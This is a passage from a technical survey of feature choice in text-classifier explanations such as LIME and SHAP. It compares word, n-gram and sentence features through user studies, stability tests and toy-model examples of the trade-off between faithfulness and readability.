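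Burger and colleagues tested only words, so we can't tell from their results whether other units are more stable. Explanations that use a short list of sentences can be stable because a method can try every combination. Twelve sentences, for example, have 4,096 combinations, fewer than LIME's default number of queries. Two runs that try them all give identical coefficients as long as f always returns the same output for the same text.

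The choice of explanation features also matters because a poor fit makes the coefficients depend on which perturbed texts are sampled. In the "not good" model, the single-word coefficient for "good" is 0 if half of the perturbed texts contain "not", but −0.2 if 60% do. With 20 perturbed texts chosen by coin flips, the share containing "not" differs from 50% by at least ten percentage points about half the time. With 5,000, it rarely differs by more than two. Without a penalty, adding the bigram removes this variation because the fit is then exact for every sample that includes all four versions.

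In a real text, adding bigrams could make an explanation more or less stable. Bigrams reduce the misfit, but the rare ones created by deletion have unreliable coefficients. Running the explanation twice with different random seeds shows which effect is larger for a given text. It can't show whether the features are right, because LIME would give "medication" the same coefficient in every run even if the classifier looks only for "medic".

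## How people read word, n-gram and sentence explanations

Researchers can measure how readable an explanation is by testing whether it helps people predict f's output, label the text correctly, recognise the worse of two models, or answer quickly. Whether people like an explanation is a separate question, because they may like one that doesn't help them.

The tasks can also have different correct answers. If f rates a sarcastic review as positive, someone who answers "positive" has predicted f correctly but mislabelled the text.

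### Highlighted words and highlighted sentences

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared word and sentence highlights directly. Participants labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text, the second saw highlights on the words that mattered most to a BERT classifier, and the third saw highlighted sentences. For the second and third groups, highlights covered about 10% of each text, and the researchers cut off sentences that were too long to fit this limit.

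The table gives the results. The information rate is the amount of information a person's labels carry about the correct labels, divided by the average time per text, so it is higher when answers are both accurate and fast.

| Texts | Highlights | Accuracy | Seconds per text | Information rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | none | 0.87 | 42 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews | words | 0.80 | 42 | 0.005 |
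| Film reviews | sentences | 0.84 | 42 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia articles | none | 0.62 | 46 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia articles | words | 0.61 | 63 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia articles | sentences | 0.65 | 41 | 0.0018 |

Sentences did better than words on both kinds of text, but on film reviews people were most accurate with no highlights at all. Zafar and colleagues suggest that film reviews are too easy for highlights to help. Length could also explain the result, since film reviews in this dataset average 232 words, about a minute's reading, while the Wikipedia articles average 2,603. Nobody can read one of those articles in 46 seconds, so highlights may have helped by showing people where to look.

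Zafar and colleagues describe the advantage of sentences over words as significant, but it missed the threshold of p < 0.017 that they had set to account for multiple comparisons. The accuracy difference had p = 0.03 on film reviews and p = 0.10 on Wikipedia articles. Even these values are probably too low, because the test treats all labels as independent although each participant supplied 50 of them. The 2,150 labels for film reviews came from only about 43 people, and the 1,950 for Wikipedia articles from about 39. The clearest difference is that people were less accurate on film reviews with word highlights than with no highlights.

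The word condition may also have left some important words unhighlighted. When BERT split a word into several tokens, the researchers averaged the token scores. With SHAP, averaging understates the word's credit, as in the "unwatchable" example.

The study used only SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so it provides only indirect evidence about LIME. LIME might have highlighted different words and sentences, which might have changed how well people did.

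### Do sentence explanations stay the same?

Zafar and colleagues also tested explanations without human participants, using four transformer models on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. They trained each classifier twice from different random starting values and compared the top quarter of words or sentences in the two copies' explanations. The two copies mostly gave the same labels, so the researchers wanted their explanations to agree. With SHAP, sentence explanations agreed more than word explanations for all four models on film reviews and medical abstracts, but less for all four on Wikipedia articles.

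A second test compared a trained classifier with one whose upper layers had random weights. Explanations of the two classifiers should differ, and sentence explanations differed more than word explanations in 10 of 12 cases. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarters of the two explanations shared no sentences 49% of the time and no words 8% of the time.

Part of that gap arises because reviews have few sentences. A quarter of ten sentences is two or three, and two random pairs drawn from ten sentences have none in common 62% of the time, whereas two random sets of 58 words out of 232 almost always share some. Wikipedia articles average 117 sentences, which mostly removes this problem, but sentences still distinguished the untrained model better there. With Integrated Gradients, however, words did better on this test in 10 of 12 cases.

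The results for repeated runs are clearer. Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same text and classifier. When they removed whole sentences, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher than for words in all 12 cases. When they instead summed the word scores in each sentence, the overlap was lower than for words in eight cases and higher in only three. The added stability therefore comes from removing whole sentences rather than from displaying scores by sentence, and the same should apply to LIME.

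Word explanations did better than sentence explanations on a deletion test. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each text until the classifier changed its label. With SHAP, they had to remove 15% to 39% of the text on average for words, and 50% to 65% for sentences. But this kind of test favours words, as in the ten-sentence example.

### Three words or three n-grams

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared explanations made of single words with explanations made of n-grams, here two to four words long. They explained a convolutional network that detects such n-grams, so the n-grams were close to the model's own features. The texts were positive and negative Amazon reviews and abstracts of computer science, mathematics and physics papers. The study had 367 participants for the reviews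 and 121, mostly students with the relevant background, for the abstracts.

In one task, people saw only the three fragments that an explanation ranked highest and guessed the document's class. They scored 1 for confidently naming the class the network had predicted, 0.5 for naming it without confidence, 0 for no preference, and −1 or −0.5 for naming a different class with or without confidence. Half of the network's predictions were wrong, so the task tested whether people could predict the network's output rather than the correct label.

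| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, n-grams | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.69 | – | 0.70 | – |

N-grams did better than words for every method that used both. But random n-grams also did better than random words, and on the abstracts, switching from words to n-grams produced a larger gain for random selection (0.22) than for LRP (0.18) or DeepLIFT (0.12). Three n-grams contain 6 to 12 words, so people may have benefited just from seeing more text. To test whether n-grams help for any other reason, a study would have to show equal amounts of text, as Zafar and colleagues did.

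LIME used only single words and still had the highest score. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is because LIME selects words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class, and such words tend to be typical of that class. They didn't test LIME with n-grams, so we don't know whether n-grams would have raised its score. LRP and DeepLIFT scored each n-gram by summing its words' scores, which doesn't measure interactions between the words.

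People found it much harder to recognise the worse of two networks. They saw both networks' explanations for the same prediction and chose the more reasonable network. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights, even though the networks' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) were 0.90 and 0.81. On the abstracts, when both networks were right, LRP scored 0.24 with n-grams and −0.01 with words, while DeepLIFT scored 0.22 with n-grams and 0.13 with words. LIME scored 0.02.

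People sometimes judged these explanations by their appearance. They tended to prefer the network with more highlighted fragments, and they marked down fragments that crossed a sentence boundary. An n-gram method that ignores punctuation can therefore make a good model look unreasonable.

#### When the evidence points both ways

The last task used predictions the network was unsure about. People saw its probabilities, along with three fragments in favour of the predicted class and three against it, and had to guess the true class without seeing the text. On the abstracts, LRP scored 0.17 with n-grams and −0.06 with words, while LIME scored −0.02. On the reviews, all methods scored close to zero.

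One of the reviews shows why isolated words can leave people undecided. The customer writes that a kitchen tool was "not what I wanted" and that its handles "didn't fit comfortably". The network gives the review a 0.514 probability of being positive. LIME lists "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps" as evidence for a positive review, and "not", "else" and "someone" as evidence against. Readers can't tell from these lists that the review negates both "comfortably" and "wanted".

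LRP lists the n-gram "not what I wanted" as evidence for the positive class, but a reader will probably still recognise it as a complaint. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni point out that this helps people label a text correctly even when the method assigns a fragment to the wrong class. It does not help them understand the network, because they are relying on their own reading of the phrase rather than on the class the explanation assigned to it.

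### What people learn from repeated explanations

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could use what they had learned from explanations once the explanations were gone. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, while the study's BERT classifier got 89.8% right, so participants couldn't rely on their own judgment of a review to predict the classifier's output.

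For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's answer. They then had up to three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the review, without changing what the guest had experienced. After every edit, they saw the new prediction. The session had 20 training reviews with highlights and 10 test reviews without them.

Two of the explanations came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It gave the same label as BERT for 88.2% of them. Unlike LIME's surrogate, it describes the classifier across all reviews. One group saw words highlighted according to their weights in the linear model. Another group also saw the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

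| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Fall in BERT's confidence in the test, percentage points | Predictions reversed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| the same weights plus word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

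None of the explanations made people significantly better at predicting BERT's output. Only weights and word lists together clearly improved their editing in the test. The effect of the weights alone could have been due to chance.

LIME did poorly even though participants used its highlights. The first word they replaced in a review was among the top fifth of LIME's highlighted words 67% of the time, a higher rate than with any other explanation. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the imitation.

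LIME and the imitation both give credit to single words, so the choice of explanation features can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a word has the same weight in the imitation wherever it occurs, whereas its LIME coefficient can change with the surrounding text. After seeing 20 reviews with the imitation's weights, people may have learned that the classifier associates "my" and "family" with fake reviews, but they couldn't have learned such associations from LIME's changing coefficients. The word lists made the associations even easier to learn.

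People learned little about predicting the model's output even from an exact explanation. Arora and colleagues also tested a logistic regression that used TF-IDF values of single words, and highlighted words by its actual coefficients. Participants guessed its output correctly 54.5% of the time with the highlights and 53.1% without them. During training, participants lowered the model's confidence by 21.3 points with the coefficients, compared with 8.0 points without them. In the test, the advantage shrank to about 3 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero.

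The number of features probably matters too. In an earlier experiment that Arora and colleagues cite, people could predict the output of a linear model of property values when it had two features, but not when it had eight, which is still fewer than LIME's default of ten words. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person study in which longer explanations and repeated variables made people slower and less satisfied. A list with separate entries for "good" and "not good" also repeats a word, and the reader has to add the overlapping credits.

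### How colour changes the importance people see

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people see the importance that a highlight is supposed to show. They showed 50 people 150 short sentences each, with every word in a random shade of red, and asked how important one word in each sentence had been to a sentiment classifier. Since the shades were random, any pattern in the ratings that the shade didn't explain had to come from the readers or the display.

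The shade had by far the largest effect, but at the same shade, words seemed more important the longer they were, up to about eight letters. Participants also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Some wrote that they had lowered a rating because they didn't see why the word should matter. They had mixed their own judgment of the sentence with what the colours showed about the classifier.

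A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length. A third, with 60 people, used Integrated Gradients instead of random shades and again found the word-length effect. That effect disappeared when bars in a separate area replaced the colours, probably because a longer word no longer had a larger coloured patch. Most of the other distortions remained.

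If area is the cause, highlighted phrases and sentences could be affected even more, since they cover much more of the page. This is a guess, because Schuff and colleagues varied only word length.

#### The effect of a neighbouring highlight

A word's apparent importance also depends on the colour of the words next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings for words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. They analysed ratings from 64 participants who saw random importance values and 36 who saw SHAP values. They also recorded whether the rated word formed a common phrase with its neighbour, as "New" and "York" do.

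With random values, a strongly coloured word on the left made the next word of the same phrase seem more important if that next word had a medium shade. Outside a phrase, a strongly coloured neighbour made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, the neighbour on the right affected ratings within phrases instead, raising or lowering them depending on the rated word's own shade. In these experiments, the effect depended on phrase boundaries and on which side the neighbour was, but the results don't give a rule that predicts every case.

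In the toy model, the single-word surrogate gives "not" a coefficient of −1 and "good" a coefficient of 0. Colouring the words separately would make "not" dark and leave "good" white. Two of the effects that Schuff and colleagues found may lead readers to see less difference between the two words than the coefficients indicate, because "not" is short and expresses no sentiment of its own, while "good" is a sentiment word.

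The neighbouring highlight could raise or lower readers' rating of "good". If they treat "not good" as one phrase and the colour spreads, "good" will seem more important than its coefficient indicates. This would happen to be correct, since the model does depend on "good". If they compare the two words instead, "good" will seem even less relevant than it does alone. Jacovi and colleagues found the spreading effect from a word on the left only for medium shades, so it might not occur when "good" is completely white.

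Both studies asked about importance, not about whether a word counted for or against a label, so they can't show how people read a green "good" beside a red "not", which a tool might display if its surrogate gives the words opposite signs. A single bar or highlight for the whole phrase would avoid the opposing colors, but readers would no longer see each word's separate effect.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

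Recent user studies have mostly compared highlights with other forms of explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people assessed explanations of a system that identifies fake reviews. Many found word highlights confusing or arbitrary because the highlights didn't show why a word mattered. They described explanations in ordinary language as easier to read and more convincing, though these findings are opinions rather than test results.

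*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested whether people could predict a model's output. Explanations based on concepts, which are broader themes that the method finds in the texts, significantly improved people's predictions. Without any explanation, participants were already correct 80.8% of the time on beer reviews and 70.8% on news articles. People can often predict an accurate classifier's output by labelling the text themselves, so a high score alone doesn't show that they understood the explanation.

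*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) addresses the choice of features more directly, since it asks people to rate explanations whose features were selected partly for being understandable, but it uses tabular data rather than text. The result of CafGa's user study is also a preference.

No user study from these two years appears to compare single words, n-grams and sentences as explanation features for a current large language model. The direct comparisons used a convolutional network in 2019 and BERT in 2021. People's difficulties with colours and isolated words probably haven't changed much since then, but the tasks have changed, because a long answer from a language model has no single label for a participant to guess.

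### Labels that readers can't decipher

All these experiments assume that people can read the words in the explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* tested this assumption for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. SHAP and LIME pass their labels to the plotting library Matplotlib, and Matplotlib versions up to 3.10.8 draw the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, they also fail to join letters that should connect. The coefficients are correct, but a reader can't tell which words they belong to.

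The test measured how accurately a text-recognition program could read 200 plotted feature words per language, including some bigrams. The error rate is the number of character changes needed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length. The usual workaround reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, while SHAP-RTL, the package introduced in the study, draws the labels itself.

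| Language | Default, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixes most of the default output. It also breaks the workaround by reordering letters that the workaround has already reordered. Upgrading the library can therefore make readable labels unreadable without an error message.

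The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition program, which had similar difficulty with larger reference images of correctly drawn words. No people took part, so the test shows that the labels can be recovered, but it doesn't show whether readers understand the explanations. Even with SHAP-RTL, the bars and force plots still run from left to right.

These scripts also limit the choice of explanation features. SHAP-RTL needs whole words because letters in Arabic script change shape depending on their neighbours, so a fragment of a word has no correct form on its own. An Urdu reader may not recognise the pieces of a word at all, whereas an English reader can make some sense of "un", "watch" and "able" as separate bars.

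## Whether readability costs faithfulness

The argument for a trade-off is that adding features to a surrogate never worsens its best possible fit, because the new coefficients can always be zero, but people find explanations with more features harder to read. A readable explanation would therefore have to fit worse and be less faithful.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) similarly claims that making surrogates simple often makes them less faithful. It adds that a surrogate can be so unfaithful that two models with different behaviour get the same explanation. The paper is about gradient-based explanations, but single-word surrogates have this problem too, as the toy model and its lookalike 0.5 − n showed.

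### The trade-off in LIME's objective

Ribeiro and colleagues built the trade-off into LIME's definition. From a family of simple models, LIME picks the surrogate h that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,h,\pi)+\Omega(h)$$

The first term is the misfit, the weighted squared error on the perturbed texts. The second is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree. For text, the penalty is zero up to a fixed number of words and infinite beyond it. With a limit of ten, an explanation can use up to ten words without penalty but can't include an eleventh, however much it would improve the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same limit for every text, though they mention that it could vary with how much the user can handle.

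Someone has to choose the features before the minimisation starts, and Ribeiro and colleagues warn that this choice can rule out a good explanation. Their example is an image classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches, and the presence or absence of patches can't represent the tone of the whole picture. Similarly, for ELI5's rule about text length, a list of a hundred words would have been harder to read than a list of ten and hardly more faithful.

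They also warn that a linear surrogate may fail if f is strongly nonlinear even close to the original text. A different kind of surrogate can then help without new features. A small decision tree reproduces the toy model exactly from single words. It returns 0 without "good", +1 for "good" without "not", and −1 when both words are present. Sokol and colleagues recommend choosing the type of surrogate by the kind of answer people need, such as a bar chart of importance or a set of logical conditions.

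### When more features improve the fit

More features are sure to help only if they are added to the existing ones and the surrogates with and without them are fitted to the same perturbed texts. Adding "not good" to "not" and "good" met these conditions and raised R² from 0.5 to 1.

Replacing words with phrases or sentences does not meet these conditions, because it also changes the perturbed texts. When "not good" was a single removal unit, its surrogate had an R² of 1, but only on two texts. We can also score that surrogate on all four texts, counting the phrase as absent if either word is missing. It correctly predicts −1 for the original and 0 for "not" and the empty text, but it predicts 0 instead of +1 for "good". Its R² is 0.5, the same as for the single-word surrogate. The coarser explanation therefore fit no worse than the single-word one, whether scored on its own two texts or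 on all four.

LIME computes R² on the same perturbed texts it used for fitting, as a copy of its source code on uithub shows. Even useless features can therefore raise R², and they raise it more when there are fewer texts. With 5,000 equally weighted texts and 100 single-word features, adding 99 useless bigrams would remove about 2% of the unexplained variance by chance. Adding all 4,950 possible word pairs would remove all of it, but the surrogate would then do badly on held-out texts, such as those ELI5 uses.

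A good fit is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Adding word pairs doubled the fit for the three-word rule, but it gave each single word a negative coefficient that was misleading on its own.

### When more features are harder to read

The psychological case for short explanations rests on the limits of memory. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites classic studies in which people could hold about seven separate pieces of information in short-term memory, and could handle only four or five if the pieces interacted. LIME's default of ten words exceeds both numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues also think nobody could make sense of hundreds or thousands of contributing features, but add that readability depends on the audience. A machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while a layperson may prefer a few weighted words.

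Sokol and Flach worry less about long explanations when they are explanations of text. A perturbed text can't have more tokens than the original, so a tool can colour every token in place and the reader doesn't need a separate list. This works for single words, but when two bigrams overlap, the word they share would need a colour for each.

A limit on the number of pieces of information still allows each piece to contain several words. Showing "not good" as one bar gives readers a familiar phrase, so they don't have to guess how separate bars for "not" and "good" combine. In the experiment with reviews and abstracts, people guessed a network's output better from three n-grams than from three words, though the n-grams also contained more text.

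However, one feature can be harder to understand than ten. In the extreme case, a surrogate's only feature could be f's own output. The surrogate would fit f perfectly and its explanation would be a single bar, but the reader would learn nothing about how f produces that output.

A more realistic example is a text of 100 words, half of which add 0.1 to the score while the other half subtract 0.1. If we flip a coin for each word to decide whether to keep it, ten single-word bars explain 10% of the variance in the score. One feature, the number of favourable words left minus the number of unfavourable ones, explains all of it. But to use that bar, the reader must know which group each of the 100 words belongs to, so the explanation has fewer bars but a more complex label.

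When f relies on many unrelated words, as it does here, the trade-off seems unavoidable. A penalty that only counts terms would not distinguish a simple label from a complicated one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) proposes a penalty that can include "semantic load" as well as size, which could in principle cover difficult labels.

### Choosing which terms to show

Suppose a tool can show only one or two terms for the toy model. The table gives the fit of each possible selection when all four versions of "not good" are equally likely.

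| Terms shown | R² |
|---|---|
| "good" | 0 |
| "not" | 0.50 |
| "not good" | 0.67 |
| "good", "not" | 0.50 |
| "not", "not good" | 0.75 |
| "good", "not good" | 1.00 |

With one bar, the best single word explains half the variance and the bigram explains two thirds. With two bars, single words alone still explain half, but adding the bigram to the available features raises this to all of the variance. In both cases, having more features to choose from improves the fit without making the explanation longer. A larger pool can't worsen the best fit at any limit on the number of bars, because the old selection is still available. Explaining the last third of the variance does make the explanation harder to read, because it takes a second bar that overlaps with the first.

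The software also has to find the best selection. LIME's documentation describes two rules, and the choice between them depends on the number of terms requested:

1. For up to six terms, LIME adds one term at a time, always the one that raises R² most.
2. For more than six, LIME fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients, ignoring the sign. (It first multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value in the original text, which is 1 for every word.)
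3. In both cases, it then fits a new surrogate to the chosen terms alone.

Text explanations show ten terms by default, so the software selects the terms with the largest coefficients. The original paper instead used a lasso, which the software still offers.

The LIME package has no bigram features for text, but its selection code would work with them. For the toy model and a limit of two terms, adding terms one at a time picks "not good" first and then "good", which is the best pair. This greedy rule fails for a slightly different model in which "superb" alone scores +3, "not superb" scores −1, and texts without "superb" score 0. On their own, "not" explains 44% of the variance, "not superb" 33% and "superb" 11%. The greedy rule therefore picks "not" and then "superb", which together explain 56% of the variance, although "superb" and "not superb" would explain all of it.

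Choosing the features with the largest coefficients explains this model correctly, because the full fit gives +3 to "superb", 0 to "not" and −4 to "not superb". This rule can fail when features always disappear together, as when the ridge penalty split the −1 for "not good" into three coefficients of −1/3. Ten other words with coefficients of 0.4 would then take all ten places and exclude the phrase with the largest effect in the text. The greedy rule would have picked one of the phrase's three features first and given it the full −1.

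These losses come from the selection rule, so a better search could avoid them. Koriche and colleagues point out that finding the best selection is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. In their experiments, an exact solver found the provably best selection within seconds on small and medium problems. On the largest problems, it could not prove that its answer was the best, but a faster approximate method still worked well.

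They also found that LIME stays within the limit on terms but systematically fails to reproduce f's output for the input it explains. Their own explanations have to match that output exactly. In the toy model, forcing the single-word surrogate to predict −1 for "not good" lowers its R² from 1/2 to 1/3 and changes the coefficient of "good" from 0 to −1/3. This agrees with their observation that LIME sometimes fits the perturbed inputs better because it doesn't have to match f's output on the original. The surrogate that uses only the bigram already predicts −1 for the full text, so the requirement doesn't lower its R².

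Here two kinds of accuracy compete, and the two explanations are equally easy to read. Sokol and colleagues likewise planned separate measures for three "competing objectives", none of which is readability: how well a surrogate approximates the nearest decision boundary, the model's local behaviour and the model as a whole.

### Features as part of the question

If the features define the question that an explanation answers, as Sokol and Flach hold, they should suit the people who ask it. A moderator may want to know which sentence of a post led to its removal, while a developer may want to know whether negation affects the classifier's output. Sentence features suit the moderator's question but are useless for the developer's. On this view, a sentence explanation answers the moderator's question without sacrificing faithfulness for readability. A list of words, however closely it fits f,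 would leave the moderator to work out the answer.

Taken too far, this view could justify almost any explanation. "Medication, 1" accurately describes the effect of deleting whole words, even though the classifier checks only for "medic". The defence works only if readers know which question the explanation answers. A bar chart of words doesn't show this, but a caption such as "effect of deleting the whole word" would.

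Sokol and Flach themselves give the main argument for automatic defaults. Someone has to tailor features to a particular audience, or even a particular text, which is impractical without a concrete use. A program can split text at spaces without human help, so researchers can create and evaluate explanations for thousands of texts. Sokol and Flach therefore look for features that a program can generate but that still correspond to meaningful concepts. For text, they suggest using n-grams as well as single words, and perhaps reducing words to their stems.

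Fixed defaults also make it harder to choose features that hide a problem. In the review with the weekday shortcut, a word-level explanation showed that "Friday" counted as much as "dull". Treating the whole sentence as one feature would have hidden this, so a company that wanted its classifier to look sensible could choose sentence-level features. But Sokol and colleagues argue that no single explainer can be best for every problem, so a default that makes comparisons fair may still serve a given user badly.

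A developer can often have both a readable surrogate and a faithful one by fitting both to the same perturbed texts and outputs of f. If the removal unit is the word, the developer can fit a standard word surrogate and one with bigrams to the same 5,000 outputs, without querying f again. Switching to sentences as removal units would require new queries.

### Fitting many features and showing few

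One compromise is to fit a surrogate with many features and show the reader a simpler version. *Context-Adaptive Inference* similarly recommends accompanying a complex surrogate with readable summaries, such as a compact set of rules.

The table shows several ways to display the toy model's exact surrogate.

| Display | Bars | What the numbers correctly describe |
|---|---|---|
| all nonzero terms | "good" +1, "not good" −2 | f's output for all four texts |
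| total for the phrase | "not good" −1 | the effect of the phrase as a whole |
| bigram's credit split between its words | "good" 0, "not" −1 | each word's average effect |
| largest term, unchanged | "not good" −2 | the interaction |
| largest term, fitted again | "not good" −1.33 | the full phrase compared with the average of the other three versions |

Three of these displays show one bar with the same label but different numbers. Without a caption, a reader would probably take any of these numbers for the effect of the phrase, but only −1 is correct. Even the display with −1 doesn't show the effect of removing "not" alone. A reader might expect that edit to raise the score by 1 at most, but it raises the score by 2.

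Refitting the surrogate after dropping terms matters more when the dropped terms offset the ones that remain. For the three-word rule, the surrogate with words and pairs gave each word a coefficient of −0.25 and each pair 0.5, with an R² of 0.86. If a tool hides the three words without refitting, the remaining bars and the intercept add up to 1.6 for the full text, where f returns 1. If it refits the three pairs, each gets 0.3, the prediction is 0.8 and R² is 0.77. The refitted surrogate has half as many bars and no misleading negative coefficients, and its R² is only slightly lower. A surrogate with just the three single words would have had an R² of only 0.43.

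The loss can be much larger for a real language model. ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to keep its fit, and nobody has shown that ten of them would preserve most of it. A tool that displays ten terms should report the fit of those ten, as LIME does, because the R² of the full surrogate would make the display look more accurate than it is. The tool could also show the short list by default and let readers who need an exact prediction open the full one.
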